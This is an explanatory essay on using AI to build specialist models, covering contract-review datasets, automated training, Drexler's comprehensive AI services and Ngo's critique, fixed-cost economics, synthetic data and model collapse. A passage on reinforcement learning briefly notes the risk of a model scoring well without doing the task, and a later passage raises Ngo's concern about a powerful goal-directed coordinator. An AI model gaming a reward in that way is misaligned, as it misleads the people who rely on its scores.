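# Using AI to train other AI: building specialist models with less human work

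## How an AI model is made and which steps need people

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written by a programmer. Most current models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. During training, software feeds examples to the network, measures the error in its output and adjusts the weights to reduce it. For most of the field's history, people did nearly everything else. They decided what the model should do, gathered and labelled the examples, wrote the training code, compared versions and checked the result. Using AI to train other AI means handing part of this work to existing models.

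A specialist is a model, or an add-on to a model, trained to do one task or a narrow family of tasks well, such as pulling the payment terms out of contracts. A generalist, like the models behind ChatGPT or Claude, handles many kinds of task without separate training for each. The scope of AI is the range of tasks that all available systems can together do to a stated standard. If a specialist takes a year of expert labour to build, developers will build one only for tasks valuable enough to justify that work, and many tasks will never get one. A human bottleneck is a step that cannot go faster or cover more tasks because it depends on people's work.

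### Making a contract reader

In contract review, for example, two teams built similar specialist models five years apart, and the earlier team relied on people for almost all of the work. For *CUAD*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) worked with the Atticus Project, a non-profit organisation of legal experts, on models that find the important clauses in commercial contracts.

Even choosing the task required legal knowledge. The team distinguished finding clauses from advising a client on their risks, and aimed only to find clauses. Legal professionals then chose 41 kinds of clause that a reviewer would want to see, such as governing law and promises not to disparage the other party.

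Collecting the contracts was fairly easy, since US companies must file certain contracts in a free public database. Most of the work was labelling them. Law students trained for 70 to 100 hours each before marking any contracts for the dataset. They worked from more than a hundred pages of rules, and three more annotators verified every label. The project took a year and produced about 13,000 labelled clauses in 510 contracts. Hendrycks and colleagues valued the labels at over $2 million, assuming that people reviewed each of 9,283 pages at least four times, at five to ten minutes a page and $500 an hour. That comes to between 3,100 and 6,200 hours, or $1.5 million to $3.1 million. These figures estimate what it would cost to replace the labels, not what anyone paid for them. A lawyer at a large firm charges $500 an hour, but students did the first round of marking.

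Even this careful process left errors in the labels. *LexGLUE* (2021), a collection of legal language tests, considered including the dataset but left it out, partly because every model scored so badly on it and partly because some labels were inconsistent. For the parties to a contract, for instance, annotators had sometimes marked only a company name and sometimes a long phrase.

The next step is to obtain a model to train. In pretraining, the first and largest training stage, a model learns to predict text or other data and picks up a broad base of information. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading generalist from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Makers of specialists almost always skip pretraining and start from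 someone else's pretrained model, as Hendrycks and colleagues did.

Post-training is everything done after pretraining to turn the model into a useful assistant or specialist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this stage as only moderately demanding in compute (the processing power used for training) but "highly labour-intensive". The most common form is fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the wanted behaviour. In the contract project, the model received part of a contract and a question about one kind of clause, and had to give the start and end of the relevant passage. Training adjusted the model's weights to bring its answers closer to the lawyers' answers.

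People had to supervise the training. More than 99% of the stretches of text contained none of the 41 clauses, so a model trained in the ordinary way would usually learn to answer that no clause was present. To prevent this, Hendrycks and colleagues had to reduce the influence of the empty stretches. They also had to choose settings, such as the size of each adjustment to the weights and the number of passes over the data. They tried three values of one and two of the other, and kept the best of the six combinations.

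Their experiments also showed that the bottleneck was expert labels, which took a year to produce and helped the models far more than raw text did. Each model got a score from 0 to 100 that combined how many of the right clauses it found with how few wrong ones it flagged. Extra pretraining on eight gigabytes of unlabelled contracts raised one model's score from 42.6 to 45.2. Cutting that model's labelled data to a tenth lowered its score to 27.6.

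A developer can then use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that get a high score, or reward. The reward can come from people who say which answers they prefer, or from a program that checks correctness, which works best in fields like mathematics and code. A model that reads contracts could get a reward of 1 when the notice period it gives matches the lawyers' answer and 0 otherwise. The human work shifts from writing good answers to deciding what counts as one, and someone has to make sure the model cannot score well without doing the task properly. Neither contract team reported using this method, and many specialist models are trained without it.

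Testing needs contracts that played no part in training, together with trustworthy answers to compare against. It also needs a rule for what counts as a match. Hendrycks and colleagues took the set of words *A* in the lawyers' passage and the set *B* in the model's, and divided the number of words in both by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A value of 0.5 or more counted as a match. If the lawyers marked 40 different words and the model returned those 40 with 60 others, the value would be 0.4 and the answer would fail. This threshold prevented a model from succeeding by quoting half the contract. Recall is the share of the relevant clauses that the model finds, and precision is the share of its selections that are relevant. At 80% recall, the best model of 2021 had 44% precision, so a lawyer had to read more than one irrelevant passage for every relevant one.

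The last step is deployment. Developers connect the model to other software, add filters and an interface, and release it. They then track complaints and errors and update the model for as long as the product is in use.

*A Few Good Clauses* (Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built for the same job. Olava Extract, from the legal software company Onit, pulls 26 kinds of information out of contracts. A large generalist model wrote nearly 90,000 training labels. A panel of judge models, which grade another model's output, filtered the labels for quality, and software checked the quoted passages against the contracts. The team then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises a model without changing its existing weights. Lawyers labelled only the test set of 24 contracts, with at least two lawyers on each and a senior lawyer to settle disagreements.

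Distillation means training one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). It is inexpensive, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have done it with as few as 1,000 examples. Because it requires an existing capable teacher, it is better suited to spreading abilities than to creating new ones.

Olava Extract scored 0.842 on its makers' own test, against 0.820 for the best of five commercial generalist models, and cost 78% to 97% less to run in batches. The scores are F1, an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low. The lead in accuracy is somewhat doubtful because the test was small, each model ran once, and Lincoln and colleagues computed no confidence intervals. Their model had also trained on labels in the test's format, while the generalists saw no worked examples, and some fields counted as correct only if the answer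 matched character for character. But even a tie would be impressive, because experts labelled only 24 contracts, none of them for training, whereas in 2021 they had to label 510 to get a mediocre model.

### Help with a step, a whole job, and a loop

People use the phrase "AI building AI" for three different things that don't always occur together. In the case of Olava Extract, AI helped with one step, the labelling, while people designed and ran the project. That is enough to meet some definitions. For example, *When AI Builds AI* (2026) counts any use of AI that accelerates AI research and development as automating it. The report presents the findings of an expert workshop held by CSET, a policy research group at Georgetown University.

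Having AI do every step for one model is a much bigger change. An agent, a model that works through many steps with tools, would take a request for a model that finds renewal dates in leases, gather the data, train and test the model, and return the finished specialist. The specialist need not be good at AI development, and one that reads leases cannot write training code or label data for other subjects. The agent could therefore build thousands of specialists, and widen the scope of AI a good deal, without any model becoming better at making models.

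The *Technical primer* (November 2026) from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, describes a loop in which more capable AI does more of the research, and the research produces more capable AI. People can still be part of such a loop. Bootstrapping means using existing AI systems to build better or more numerous ones, which then help with the next round. Recursive self-improvement is the extreme case, in which AI builds its own successors with no human work needed. *When AI builds itself* (2026), from the research institute of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses the term in nearly the same sense and adds, "We are not there yet". *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, by the researcher Eric Drexler, applies "recursive" more loosely, to a field of separate tools that speed up work on better tools.

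A cheap model that reads contracts is evidence about what specialist models cost, but rather weak evidence that AI can run its own research. Experts at the CSET workshop disagreed about whether growing use of AI would make progress accelerate or level off. Some observers see this use as an ordinary extension of existing software tools, and that view has some merit, since developers have been automating their own work for decades.

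### Earlier automation

Calculating gradients is the clearest early case of automating a step in building models, and it involved no AI. To adjust a network's weights, training software needs the gradient, which gives the rate at which the error changes as each weight changes. Researchers used to work out the formulas by hand for every new kind of model and then program them. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey, calls this manual method slow and prone to error. Changing each weight slightly and measuring the effect on the error avoids the formulas, but it is inaccurate and impractical with millions of weights.

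Automatic differentiation solves the problem by treating the model as a long composition of simple operations with known derivatives, which a program combines using the chain rule of calculus. The technique dates from the 1960s, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), but machine learning researchers made little use of it until the 2010s. The textbook credits the success of deep learning, the training of many-layered networks, with producing the free software packages that are now widely used. Drexler says the packages helped set off that success. Both can be true, in which case deep learning and its software already formed a modest feedback loop that relied on people.

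Developers next automated the search for good settings. The contract team's six combinations of settings were a small grid search, which tries every combination on a list. Newer methods use the results so far to choose what to try next, or abandon poor candidates early, and Drexler writes that they often cut the computation needed tenfold or more. In 2017 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google extended search to the architecture, the plan of a network's layers and connections. One network proposed designs, software trained each design and measured its accuracy, and reinforcement learning used those scores to adjust the first network so that it proposed better designs.

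Language models then began to generate training material. In late 2022, Yizhong Wang and colleagues published the Self-Instruct method. They wrote 175 example tasks, used the language model GPT-3 to generate about 52,000 more instructions with answers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the filtered results. This replaced much of the writing that large numbers of people had previously been paid to do. People still wrote the example tasks, just as Zoph and Le had chosen the accuracy measure that guided their search.

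### The division of labour in 2026

The work is still divided in much the same way, but machines now do far more of it. According to AISI, agents at AI companies write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects AI systems propose and test their own ideas. People set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

Anthropic describes its own work similarly. It divides building a leading model into engineering, which covers code, infrastructure and overseeing training, and research, which covers choosing and interpreting experiments. In engineering, staff can now give Claude a vaguely specified problem and let it choose the method. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged. In research, Anthropic reports that Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment,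 but still sees large gaps in its judgement about which goals to choose. Anthropic sells Claude, which is a reason to be more cautious about its claims of Claude's abilities than about the gaps it admits.

An outside test supports the admission. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI accept that AI can create datasets, do much of the relevant engineering and improve a score that someone else has defined. They set recent models the harder task of discovering a new training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. These are early results from a comparison with a single technique, so the figure may not hold up for long.

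Judging results also takes people time. At Anthropic, human code review has become a bottleneck because Claude produces code faster than before and people still have to read it. The company has added an automated reviewer, also Claude, that reads every proposed change first. When Anthropic ran it on old changes, it caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

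## How cheaper specialists could widen the range of tasks AI can do

Even if people still read the code and judge the results, developers can build specialists for less money by having AI do most of the other work, which makes more tasks worth automating. This would greatly widen the range of tasks AI can do only if many useful tasks are now slightly too expensive to automate, and if specialists remain worth building as generalists improve.

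### Development as one more service

The argument goes back to Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler started from the way companies actually produce AI systems, which is through research and development made up of separate tasks. Many writers on advanced AI had instead pictured a single agent that rewrites itself until it far surpasses human ability. He argued that advances in AI will gradually let people automate and speed up all human tasks. These include the parts of AI research that machines cannot yet do, so he concluded that AI will gradually automate and speed up all of AI research.

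The logic is sound, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on the first premise, which Drexler openly assumes. Anyone who doubts that AI will ever do every human task has no reason to accept the conclusion. Drexler himself expected fundamental innovations and the definition of new tasks to depend on human insight "for some time to come". The case for partial automation needs a much weaker premise. Even if machines only test and refine people's ideas, those ideas become working products sooner, and Drexler thought this could matter a great deal long before anyone automated the rest.

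Drexler uses "service" to mean a bounded job that an AI system does for a person or another system, such as translation or recognising the objects in a photograph. Developing a new service is also a service, and it includes interpreting the client's request, asking for clarification, suggesting a design, building and testing the system, and upgrading it once people have used it. Drexler named this arrangement comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. The system that builds a translator stays separate from the translator. It can use far more computing power than any one translation would justify, because every copy of the translator benefits.

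Drexler pictured all possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers a region of the space like a tile, and the gaps between tiles are tasks that no service covers yet. Adding tiles widens the range of tasks covered without making any one tile larger. When a request falls into a gap, a development service can create a new service to fill it. The first user has to wait, and someone has to pay for the data and training. Later users pay only to run the new service, and a developer who wants to fill a neighbouring gap can start from the nearest existing tile. For gaps that known training methods cannot fill, Drexler imagined a further layer of broader, slower and more expensive research systems.

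Drexler preferred many tiles to one enormous tile because of the division of labour. An organic chemist rarely uses a financial manager's knowledge in daily work, and whoever coordinates the two needs only a small part of what each knows. Drexler also cited a translation network that had thousands of small sub-networks and used several of them for each fragment of a sentence. The sub-networks came to specialise in different aspects of language during training, though nobody had assigned them subjects.

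### What a lower fixed cost buys

A simple model shows how cost affects which gaps specialists fill. Let *F* be the fixed cost of a specialist, meaning everything its developer spends before it does useful work. Its value is how much more it earns or saves over its lifetime, after running costs, than the best existing alternative. A developer builds the specialist if its value is at least *F*.

Now rank the possible tasks from most to least valuable, and suppose that a specialist for the task ranked *i* is worth *V*/*i*, with *V* = $100 million. The first is worth $100 million, the second $50 million and the hundredth $1 million. These numbers are purely illustrative and do not come from any survey of real tasks. The number of specialists worth building, *N*, follows directly:

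V/i ≥ F, so i ≤ V/F, and N = V/F

At a fixed cost of $1 million, 100 tasks qualify. At $100,000, 1,000 tasks do, so a tenfold fall in cost brings a tenfold rise in scope. Total value grows much less:

Total value = V × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N)

This sum is about 5.19*V* for 100 tasks and 7.49*V* for 1,000. Total value rises by only 44%, from $519 million to $749 million, because the 900 added specialists are worth about $255,000 each on average, compared with $5.19 million for the first 100. Developers spend $100 million in both cases, so value after development costs rises by 55%.

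AI could therefore become able to do ten times as many tasks as before with only a fairly modest economic gain. The number of tasks is still worth knowing, because a specialist model for a language with few speakers may rank near the bottom by economic value but matter enormously to the people who use it.

The results also depend on how steeply value falls from one task to the next. The table compares three assumptions, again with *V* = $100 million.

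| Value of the task ranked *i* | Tasks at *F* = $1 million | Tasks at *F* = $100,000 | Change in total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *V*/√*i* | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | about ten times as much |
| *V*/*i* | 100 | 1,000 | 44% more |
| *V*/*i*² | 10 | 31 | 4% more |

The argument that cheap specialists would greatly expand useful AI depends on an empirical claim, which its proponents rarely spell out, about how quickly value falls off beyond the most valuable tasks. Cheap specialists would transform the economy if value falls off slowly, but if it falls off steeply, developers have already built most of what is worth having.

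In this model, the cost of work that can't be automated limits how many tasks can qualify. Suppose that $100,000 of the original $1 million pays for human work that no machine can do, such as lawyers labelling the test contracts. Automation can reduce only the other $900,000. A 90% cut in that part lowers *F* to $190,000, and 526 tasks qualify. A 99% cut lowers *F* to $109,000, and 917 qualify. If the automated part became free, *F* would still be $100,000 and 1,000 tasks would qualify, so the gain in scope can't exceed tenfold. Halving the human part to $50,000 would double this limit. Once most of the work is automated, a small saving of expert time therefore adds more tasks than a large saving of computing power.

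Even the tenfold gain may be hard to reach. A hundred specialists need $10 million of this human work, and a thousand need $100 million. At $500 an hour, the rate Hendrycks and colleagues assumed for their contract labels, the lawyers' work would rise from 20,000 hours to 200,000. Experts in a small field may not have that much time to sell, and their rates would rise as developers competed for them. Drexler similarly argues in *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* that relaxing a single bottleneck brings only incremental change, while breaking all of them would be a revolution.

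The model is too pessimistic in treating every specialist as a separate project. The lawyers and students who labelled contracts in 2021 covered 41 kinds of clause in one effort, and a 42nd would have cost much less than the first. If related tasks share data, tests and experts, the fixed cost of each new specialist falls as developers cover more of those tasks. But the model also assumes that developers know each specialist's value in advance and that every attempt works, which is too optimistic.

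### One system or many

If a generalist can already do a task to the required standard, a specialist doesn't widen the range of tasks AI can do, although it may be much cheaper to run, as Onit's contract reader was. A good enough generalist could leave very few tasks for specialists to add.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who had discussed the 2019 report with Drexler, expected something like this. In *Comments on CAIS* he argued that many complex tasks do not divide cleanly. To write about Drexler's theory, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of it in mind, and that impression changed as he wrote. He could not see how one service would do the understanding and another the writing. He accepted that a capable system might well contain modules, but he objected to requiring that people specify or even understand them, because systems that learned a whole task from start to finish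 were already beating systems assembled from parts people had designed.

Ngo also observed that people use largely the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need the same faculties, building those faculties once, in one system, is more efficient. If that system could pick up new tasks as quickly as a person, nobody would need to keep retraining it.

Events have mostly supported Ngo's view of shared faculties. Drexler wrote in 2019 that it was difficult to imagine what it could even mean for a single system to generalise across the full range of human knowledge. Language models are now a fairly good example, since one network can translate, summarise a medical article and write a program. But they have also made specialists cheaper to build, because a developer can start from a pretrained model that already has the shared faculties.

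In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler describes language models as powerful general interfaces that understand requests, use tools, review results and help train other models. He argues that coordinating tools is itself a task, so the whole system can be general even if no single tool is. A general model in this role finds tasks that the existing specialists don't cover and gets them covered. Ngo had already warned that combining services to do arbitrary new tasks takes a broad understanding of the world, and that a coordinator with that understanding might be the kind of powerful, goal-directed agent Drexler hoped to make unnecessary. This is a serious safety concern, but it gives no reason to expect the system to handle a narrower range of tasks.

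Ngo and Drexler disagreed less about the range of tasks AI services could do than about what would eventually follow. Ngo was broadly sympathetic to the claim that these services could replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. He suggested that a model might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace them in most cases, without understanding law as they do. Some critics of Drexler's model later settled on a middle position that seems roughly right. They held that dividing a task up by hand is a useful shortcut when data and computing power for it are scarce, but that a system trained as a whole finds a better division by itself when they are plentiful. Generalists would then gradually take over tasks from collections of specialists, while the specialists moved on to harder or rarer ones.

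A specialist may therefore be useful for only a short time. Suppose one is worth $200,000 a year until a new generalist makes it redundant. If it has a fixed cost of $1 million, it must last five years to pay for itself, but at $100,000 it needs only six months. Lower costs can thus make a specialist worth building even when the developer expects a generalist to replace it within a few years.

### Training skill by skill

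Much of the progress of generalist models also comes from training for particular skills. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, regards this as a sign of weakness. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he describes a supply chain of companies that build environments for reinforcement learning. An environment is a set of tasks, the tools for working on them and a way to score attempts. Some environments train models to navigate a web browser, and others train them to build financial models in Excel. People do not need to rehearse every piece of software they might use. Patel argues that this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that if they will not, AI that matches people's general abilities is not close.

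There is good evidence that skill-by-skill preparation accounts for much of recent progress. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that a large fraction of the progress credited to better algorithms comes from better data. Patel quotes Millidge as saying that companies spend billions of dollars on doctors and other experts to write questions and model answers for exactly the abilities that the tests measure. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a later post on Patel's site, reports an experiment that points the same way for 2019 to 2024, although it calls this a naive interpretation of the result. In those years developers moved from about nine billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages linked on Reddit to far larger and more carefully filtered collections.

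Patel's best example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only resembled one. The AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and they could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks this reply misses what makes human workers valuable. It isn't worth building a training pipeline for one laboratory's way of preparing slides, and then another for each small task that follows.

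This argument is about cost, so the fixed-cost model applies. Suppose a classifier would save the biologist two hours a week at $50 an hour, or about $5,000 a year. A $100,000 pipeline would take twenty years to pay for itself, and Patel would be right to dismiss it. If an agent could do everything except label the example slides, and the biologist spent ten hours on that, the human work would cost $500. The project would then pay for itself within a year as long as the agent's work cost less than $4,500. The skill-by-skill method would still be clumsy, but that would matter less if machines did the tedious work.

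Cheap training helps much less with the rest of the biologist's work. Patel points out that a job involves a hundred small judgements, which differ from person to person and from day to day. Even if training were free, a specialist for a task that comes up once would be worth almost nothing, because someone would still have to notice the task, describe it and check the result. Those tasks need a system that can learn from a passing remark or a little experience. Automated training could therefore let AI do many more recurring tasks and still leave it unable to do the whole of most jobs.

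Patel raises two replies to his own argument. The first is that training a skill once and sharing it is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. He accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks people underrate how much of a job is specific to one company. The second is that companies need skill-by-skill training only until they have an automated AI researcher, which will then discover a better way to learn. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that has occupied people for most of a century. He adds that a company with this plan would not need to teach its models to make PowerPoint slides. This last point is weaker than it looks, because a company may teach its models to make slides just because customers will pay for them.

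There is some evidence on how far the skill-by-skill work can be automated. In *Trust me bro just one more RL scale* (2025), the AI safety group Redwood Research judged that AI systems would struggle to build high-quality environments mostly by themselves. It expected them to give people gradually more help, with no threshold at which everything would change. It also thought that AI systems generating their own training environments could accelerate progress, much as automated research could. On a later test described in *ImportAI 449*, an issue of the newsletter, agents that had to post-train a model scored 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions that developers had tuned, though newer agents were improving rapidly.

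The distinction between specialists and general learners may also become less clear. Patel relays Millidge's suggestion that agents could share a common core, learn what their own jobs require, and send back what they learn to be distilled into a central model. Patel expects the ability to learn on the job to arrive in stages, and in December 2025 he thought reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. If he is right, developers who want AI to do a new task will have to train it for that task in the meantime, so cheap specialists could be useful for years.

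### Finding something to practise on

An automated developer still needs examples of the task, and for many tasks nobody has collected any. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed makes this his main objection to the idea that automated AI research would quickly lead to AI that can do everything else. He argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that AI companies lack the material for it to practise most things.

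The internet contains plenty of writing about most jobs but few records of anyone doing them. Programming is an exception, because the code online is the work itself. For most other tasks, Reed says, training a language model is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. For example, he says Claude writes persuasive strategy advice for the board game Dominion but does not play it especially well. A model that learns from fewer examples would not solve this problem for tasks that have no relevant examples. Reed thinks simulation would not help much either when success depends on how customers or voters react, because nobody knows how they will react until they do.

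Reed also reports that Mechanize, which sells environments, says one engineer spends a week building each one to fix a single failure observed in a leading model. At that rate, a thousand environments would take one engineer about twenty years. AI can presumably shorten that week, but someone first has to see the model fail at a real task. Reed therefore argues that the range of tasks AI can do will grow only as fast as people put AI to work across the economy. He admits that part of his case is a guess.

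Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives the most detailed answer. It distinguishes three shortages that people often confuse: too little data of a familiar kind, data of too low a quality, and no data at all on a particular skill. The last, which Forethought calls a shortage of coverage, limits the range of tasks AI can do. Forethought expects AI research to produce learning methods that need no more examples than a person does, and it thinks those methods would work in new fields even though trained models often do not. For example, the AlphaZero method can train a network to play either chess or Go, although a network trained to play chess cannot play Go. Similarly, researchers developed the transformer, the design behind current language models, for text and later found that it also worked for images, sound and robot control.

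This is a good reply to anyone who infers that the training methods must be narrow because the trained models are. It is less effective against Reed, who doubts that researchers could recognise a good general learning method without testing it on a wide range of real problems. Forethought proposes testing candidate methods on very different digital tasks, from computer games to accounting software, and on some real tasks. That seems workable for tasks whose results software can check, but much less so for running a company.

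The learning methods would still need real examples, and Forethought thinks these would come quickly if people cooperated. For each occupation, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear cameras for four months, which would yield about 300 years of experience. Paying each person an illustrative $1,000 a month would cost $4 million, which is cheap for an occupation with many tasks but far too expensive for one laboratory's slides. For skills that belong to a single role, Forethought expects AI to learn more slowly, by shadowing the one person who does the job.

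Companies may also refuse to share their data. A firm's records of how it works are often what sets it apart, and an AI company that trained on them could sell the resulting skill to the firm's competitors. Reed thinks the owners of such data have far more power than they realise. Forethought suggests that AI companies could pay very high prices for the data, or agree to fine-tune a model that works only for that firm. It guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of an explosive speed-up in AI research, though such a speed-up is a big assumption. An exclusive arrangement would solve the firm's problem, but it would require another specialist model. If a hundred firms each wanted a private version, developers would have to build a hundred models, each worth only what a single firm gains from it, so the fixed cost of each would have to be very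 low.

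## Using AI to write training data

When real examples of a task are scarce or expensive, a developer can have a model write synthetic ones. Synthetic data is training data generated by a model or a program instead of collected from people or the world. Developers now use it in both pretraining and fine-tuning. Reed's objection about tasks whose success depends on how people react still applies.

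### From a few seeds to a dataset

*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) used most of the steps that developers follow today. It started with a pool of 175 handwritten tasks. In each round, software picked eight tasks from the pool, six written by people and two by GPT-3, and showed them to GPT-3 as examples. GPT-3 wrote new instructions, then an input and an answer for each.

For a task such as spotting grammatical errors, GPT-3 usually wrote a correct sentence when it wrote the input before the label, so the data would have contained few sentences with errors. Wang and colleagues therefore had it choose the label first and then write a sentence to fit.

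Simple rules then removed bad examples, such as tasks about pictures or identical inputs with different answers. To limit duplicates, a new instruction entered the pool only if its wording overlapped with every earlier instruction by less than 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Of 200 examples inspected, 92% had instructions that described a valid task, but only 58% had acceptable answers, and 54% were right in every part. Even so, fine-tuning on this data raised GPT-3's score on 119 unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100. An OpenAI model that had learned from human annotations scored 40.8.

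Data with so many mistakes could help because the original GPT-3 usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop when it should. Even wrong answers taught it what an answer looks like. A specialist model that reads contracts would gain much less from such data because it has to get the details right. The synthetic examples also added little to good human data. Training on a large human-made collection alone gave a score of 49.5, and training on both gave 51.6.

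Newer tools move inspection earlier. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's open-source software, with which a person or an agent specifies each field of the dataset and generates a small preview. They check the preview for repetitive or broken records and revise the specification before generating the full dataset. After training, they use the model's test failures to decide what to generate next. NVIDIA used this loop to make 11.4 million questions and answers about long documents. Over several rounds of data generation and training, experimental models' scores rose from 26% to 59% on a test of reading such documents.

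### Choosing the teacher and the source

The teacher model needs to supply whatever the student lacks. GPT-3 could teach itself in 2022 because it mostly lacked the habit of answering rather than knowledge. Having a model teach itself is also cheap and doesn't require access to a better model, but it can't add facts the model never learned.

A strong teacher model is more useful when the student lacks the skill being taught. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes training small models to work at a computer's command line. The training data came from DeepSeek-V3.2, a model with 685 billion weights, which wrote tasks and then attempted them. Training raised the score of a student with 32 billion weights from 3.4% to 27.4% on a set of 89 tasks written by people. The teacher scored 38.2%, so the student reached about 72% of the teacher's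 score with about 5% as many weights.

Rewriting an existing document is much easier for a model than writing one from scratch, presumably because the document already contains the facts. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments, led by the AI company Hugging Face, in which models turned web pages into tables, tutorials, lists of questions and mathematics problems. A teacher model with one billion weights was large enough for this task. Students trained on its mathematics problems averaged 15.3 across twelve tests, while students of a teacher 27 times as large averaged 14.8.

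The developer must also decide how much of each example should come from human-written text. Rewriting existing text keeps the data close to what people wrote, but only covers subjects they wrote about. A teacher model can invent examples on any subject, but the data will then include the model's mistakes.

A useful compromise is to keep a real document as the answer and have a model write the question. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) did this with web pages. The security company CrowdStrike did something similar with searches its analysts had written in its own query language. According to Greco and colleagues, software removed duplicates and sensitive values, then a model described each search in plain English. A specialist trained on the pairs wrote valid queries 96% of the time, compared with 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On whether its queries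 had the intended meaning, it scored only 2.50 out of 5, compared with Claude's 2.35, so the lead is small and neither model was reliable. But CrowdStrike got a competitive specialist from records it already had, without paying anyone to label them.

A model can also base invented text on real documents. In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang et al. (2026) trained a model to extract the central idea of a document and write a new document around it. When real text was limited, training on these new documents gave up to 60% of the improvement that twenty times as much real text would have given.

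### Keeping everything or only what passes

NVIDIA's pipeline for database queries generated 300,000 examples, each with a request, a made-up database and an SQL query. Software checked that the queries were valid, and five judge models scored their quality. About 68% of the examples failed, which left 96,500. Greco and colleagues report that accuracy on a standard test of such queries rose from 26.8% to 41.8%. Another of their pipelines, for web research, started with 50,000 seeds and produced about 7,000 usable records of a model searching for an answer.

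Strict filtering can also lower the student's score. Pi and colleagues trained a student with eight billion weights on a teacher's attempts at command-line tasks they had generated. The student scored 12.4% when they kept all 264,207 attempts, and 5.1% when they kept only the 83,448 that passed the tests. They suggest that failed attempts show a student what errors look like and how to recover from them.

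That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The filtered set was less than a third as large, but size can't fully explain the result, because an unfiltered set of about 140,000 attempts also reached 12.4%. That set came entirely from tasks built around a list of skills. Tasks adapted from existing problems gave only 6.2% on their own, so the filter may have removed too many attempts at the more useful skill-based tasks. A model also wrote the tests without a reference solution to check them against, so some correct attempts may have failed.

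Filtering therefore seems most valuable for short answers that a program can check, where a model can learn only the wrong answer from a wrong example. For long attempts, a developer should compare filtered and unfiltered data before discarding most of the attempts.

### Synthetic text in pretraining

Pretraining needs far more text, and developers disagree about how much of it a model should write. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes generating more than 8 trillion tokens for one model's 20-trillion-token mix. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a synthetic share of about 13%. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model pretrained on 30 trillion tokens with no synthetic text, because its developers think that abilities copied from another model are harder to steer and build on. The model scored 97% on a 2025 mathematics competition, so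 a developer with enough human text can evidently do without synthetic text in pretraining.

Hugging Face's experiments show more about what synthetic text adds because they keep the rest of the training fixed. The standard test trained a model with 1.2 billion weights on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half original. Training on the best collection of real web text gave an average score of 13.8, while mixing real text with text rewritten as tables, the best format, gave 17.2. Removing the real text lowered the score for every format in the main comparison. For tutorials, it fell from 14.3 to 12.3.

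Students trained on rewritten text did better on facts and reading comprehension but worse on some tests of common sense, which models seem to learn better from ordinary web text. Niklaus and colleagues warn that tables and question lists resemble the tests, so part of the gain may come from practice with the format. The largest student had 6.2 billion weights, which is small for a current model.

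The strongest argument for this approach is its low cost. Niklaus and colleagues used their best recipe to produce 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 hours of processor time. An earlier project needed about 352,000 hours to produce 400 billion. If processor time cost $2.50 an hour, the newer dataset would cost about $37,000.

Synthetic text matters most for languages with little text online. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) compares training on Punjabi web text alone with training on both web and synthetic text. A pool of 10 billion synthetic tokens raised the score on school mathematics in Punjabi from 66.7 to 78.2. Tripling the pool raised it only to 79.8, so the smaller pool provided most of the benefit.

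### Model collapse

If developers train each new model on the last one's output, errors can build up over the generations. Researchers call this model collapse. In the simplest case, the real data follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with variance σ². In each round, a program draws *n* samples from the latest curve, fits a new curve to them and discards everything older.

The fitted variance is the samples' average squared distance from their own mean. The samples are always a little closer to their own mean than to the true one, so on average the fitted variance comes out too small:

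expected new variance = old variance × (n − 1)/n

After *t* rounds, the expected variance is:

σ² × (1 − 1/n)^t

With *n* = 100, it falls to about 37% of the original after 100 rounds. With *n* = 10,000, it is still at 99%.

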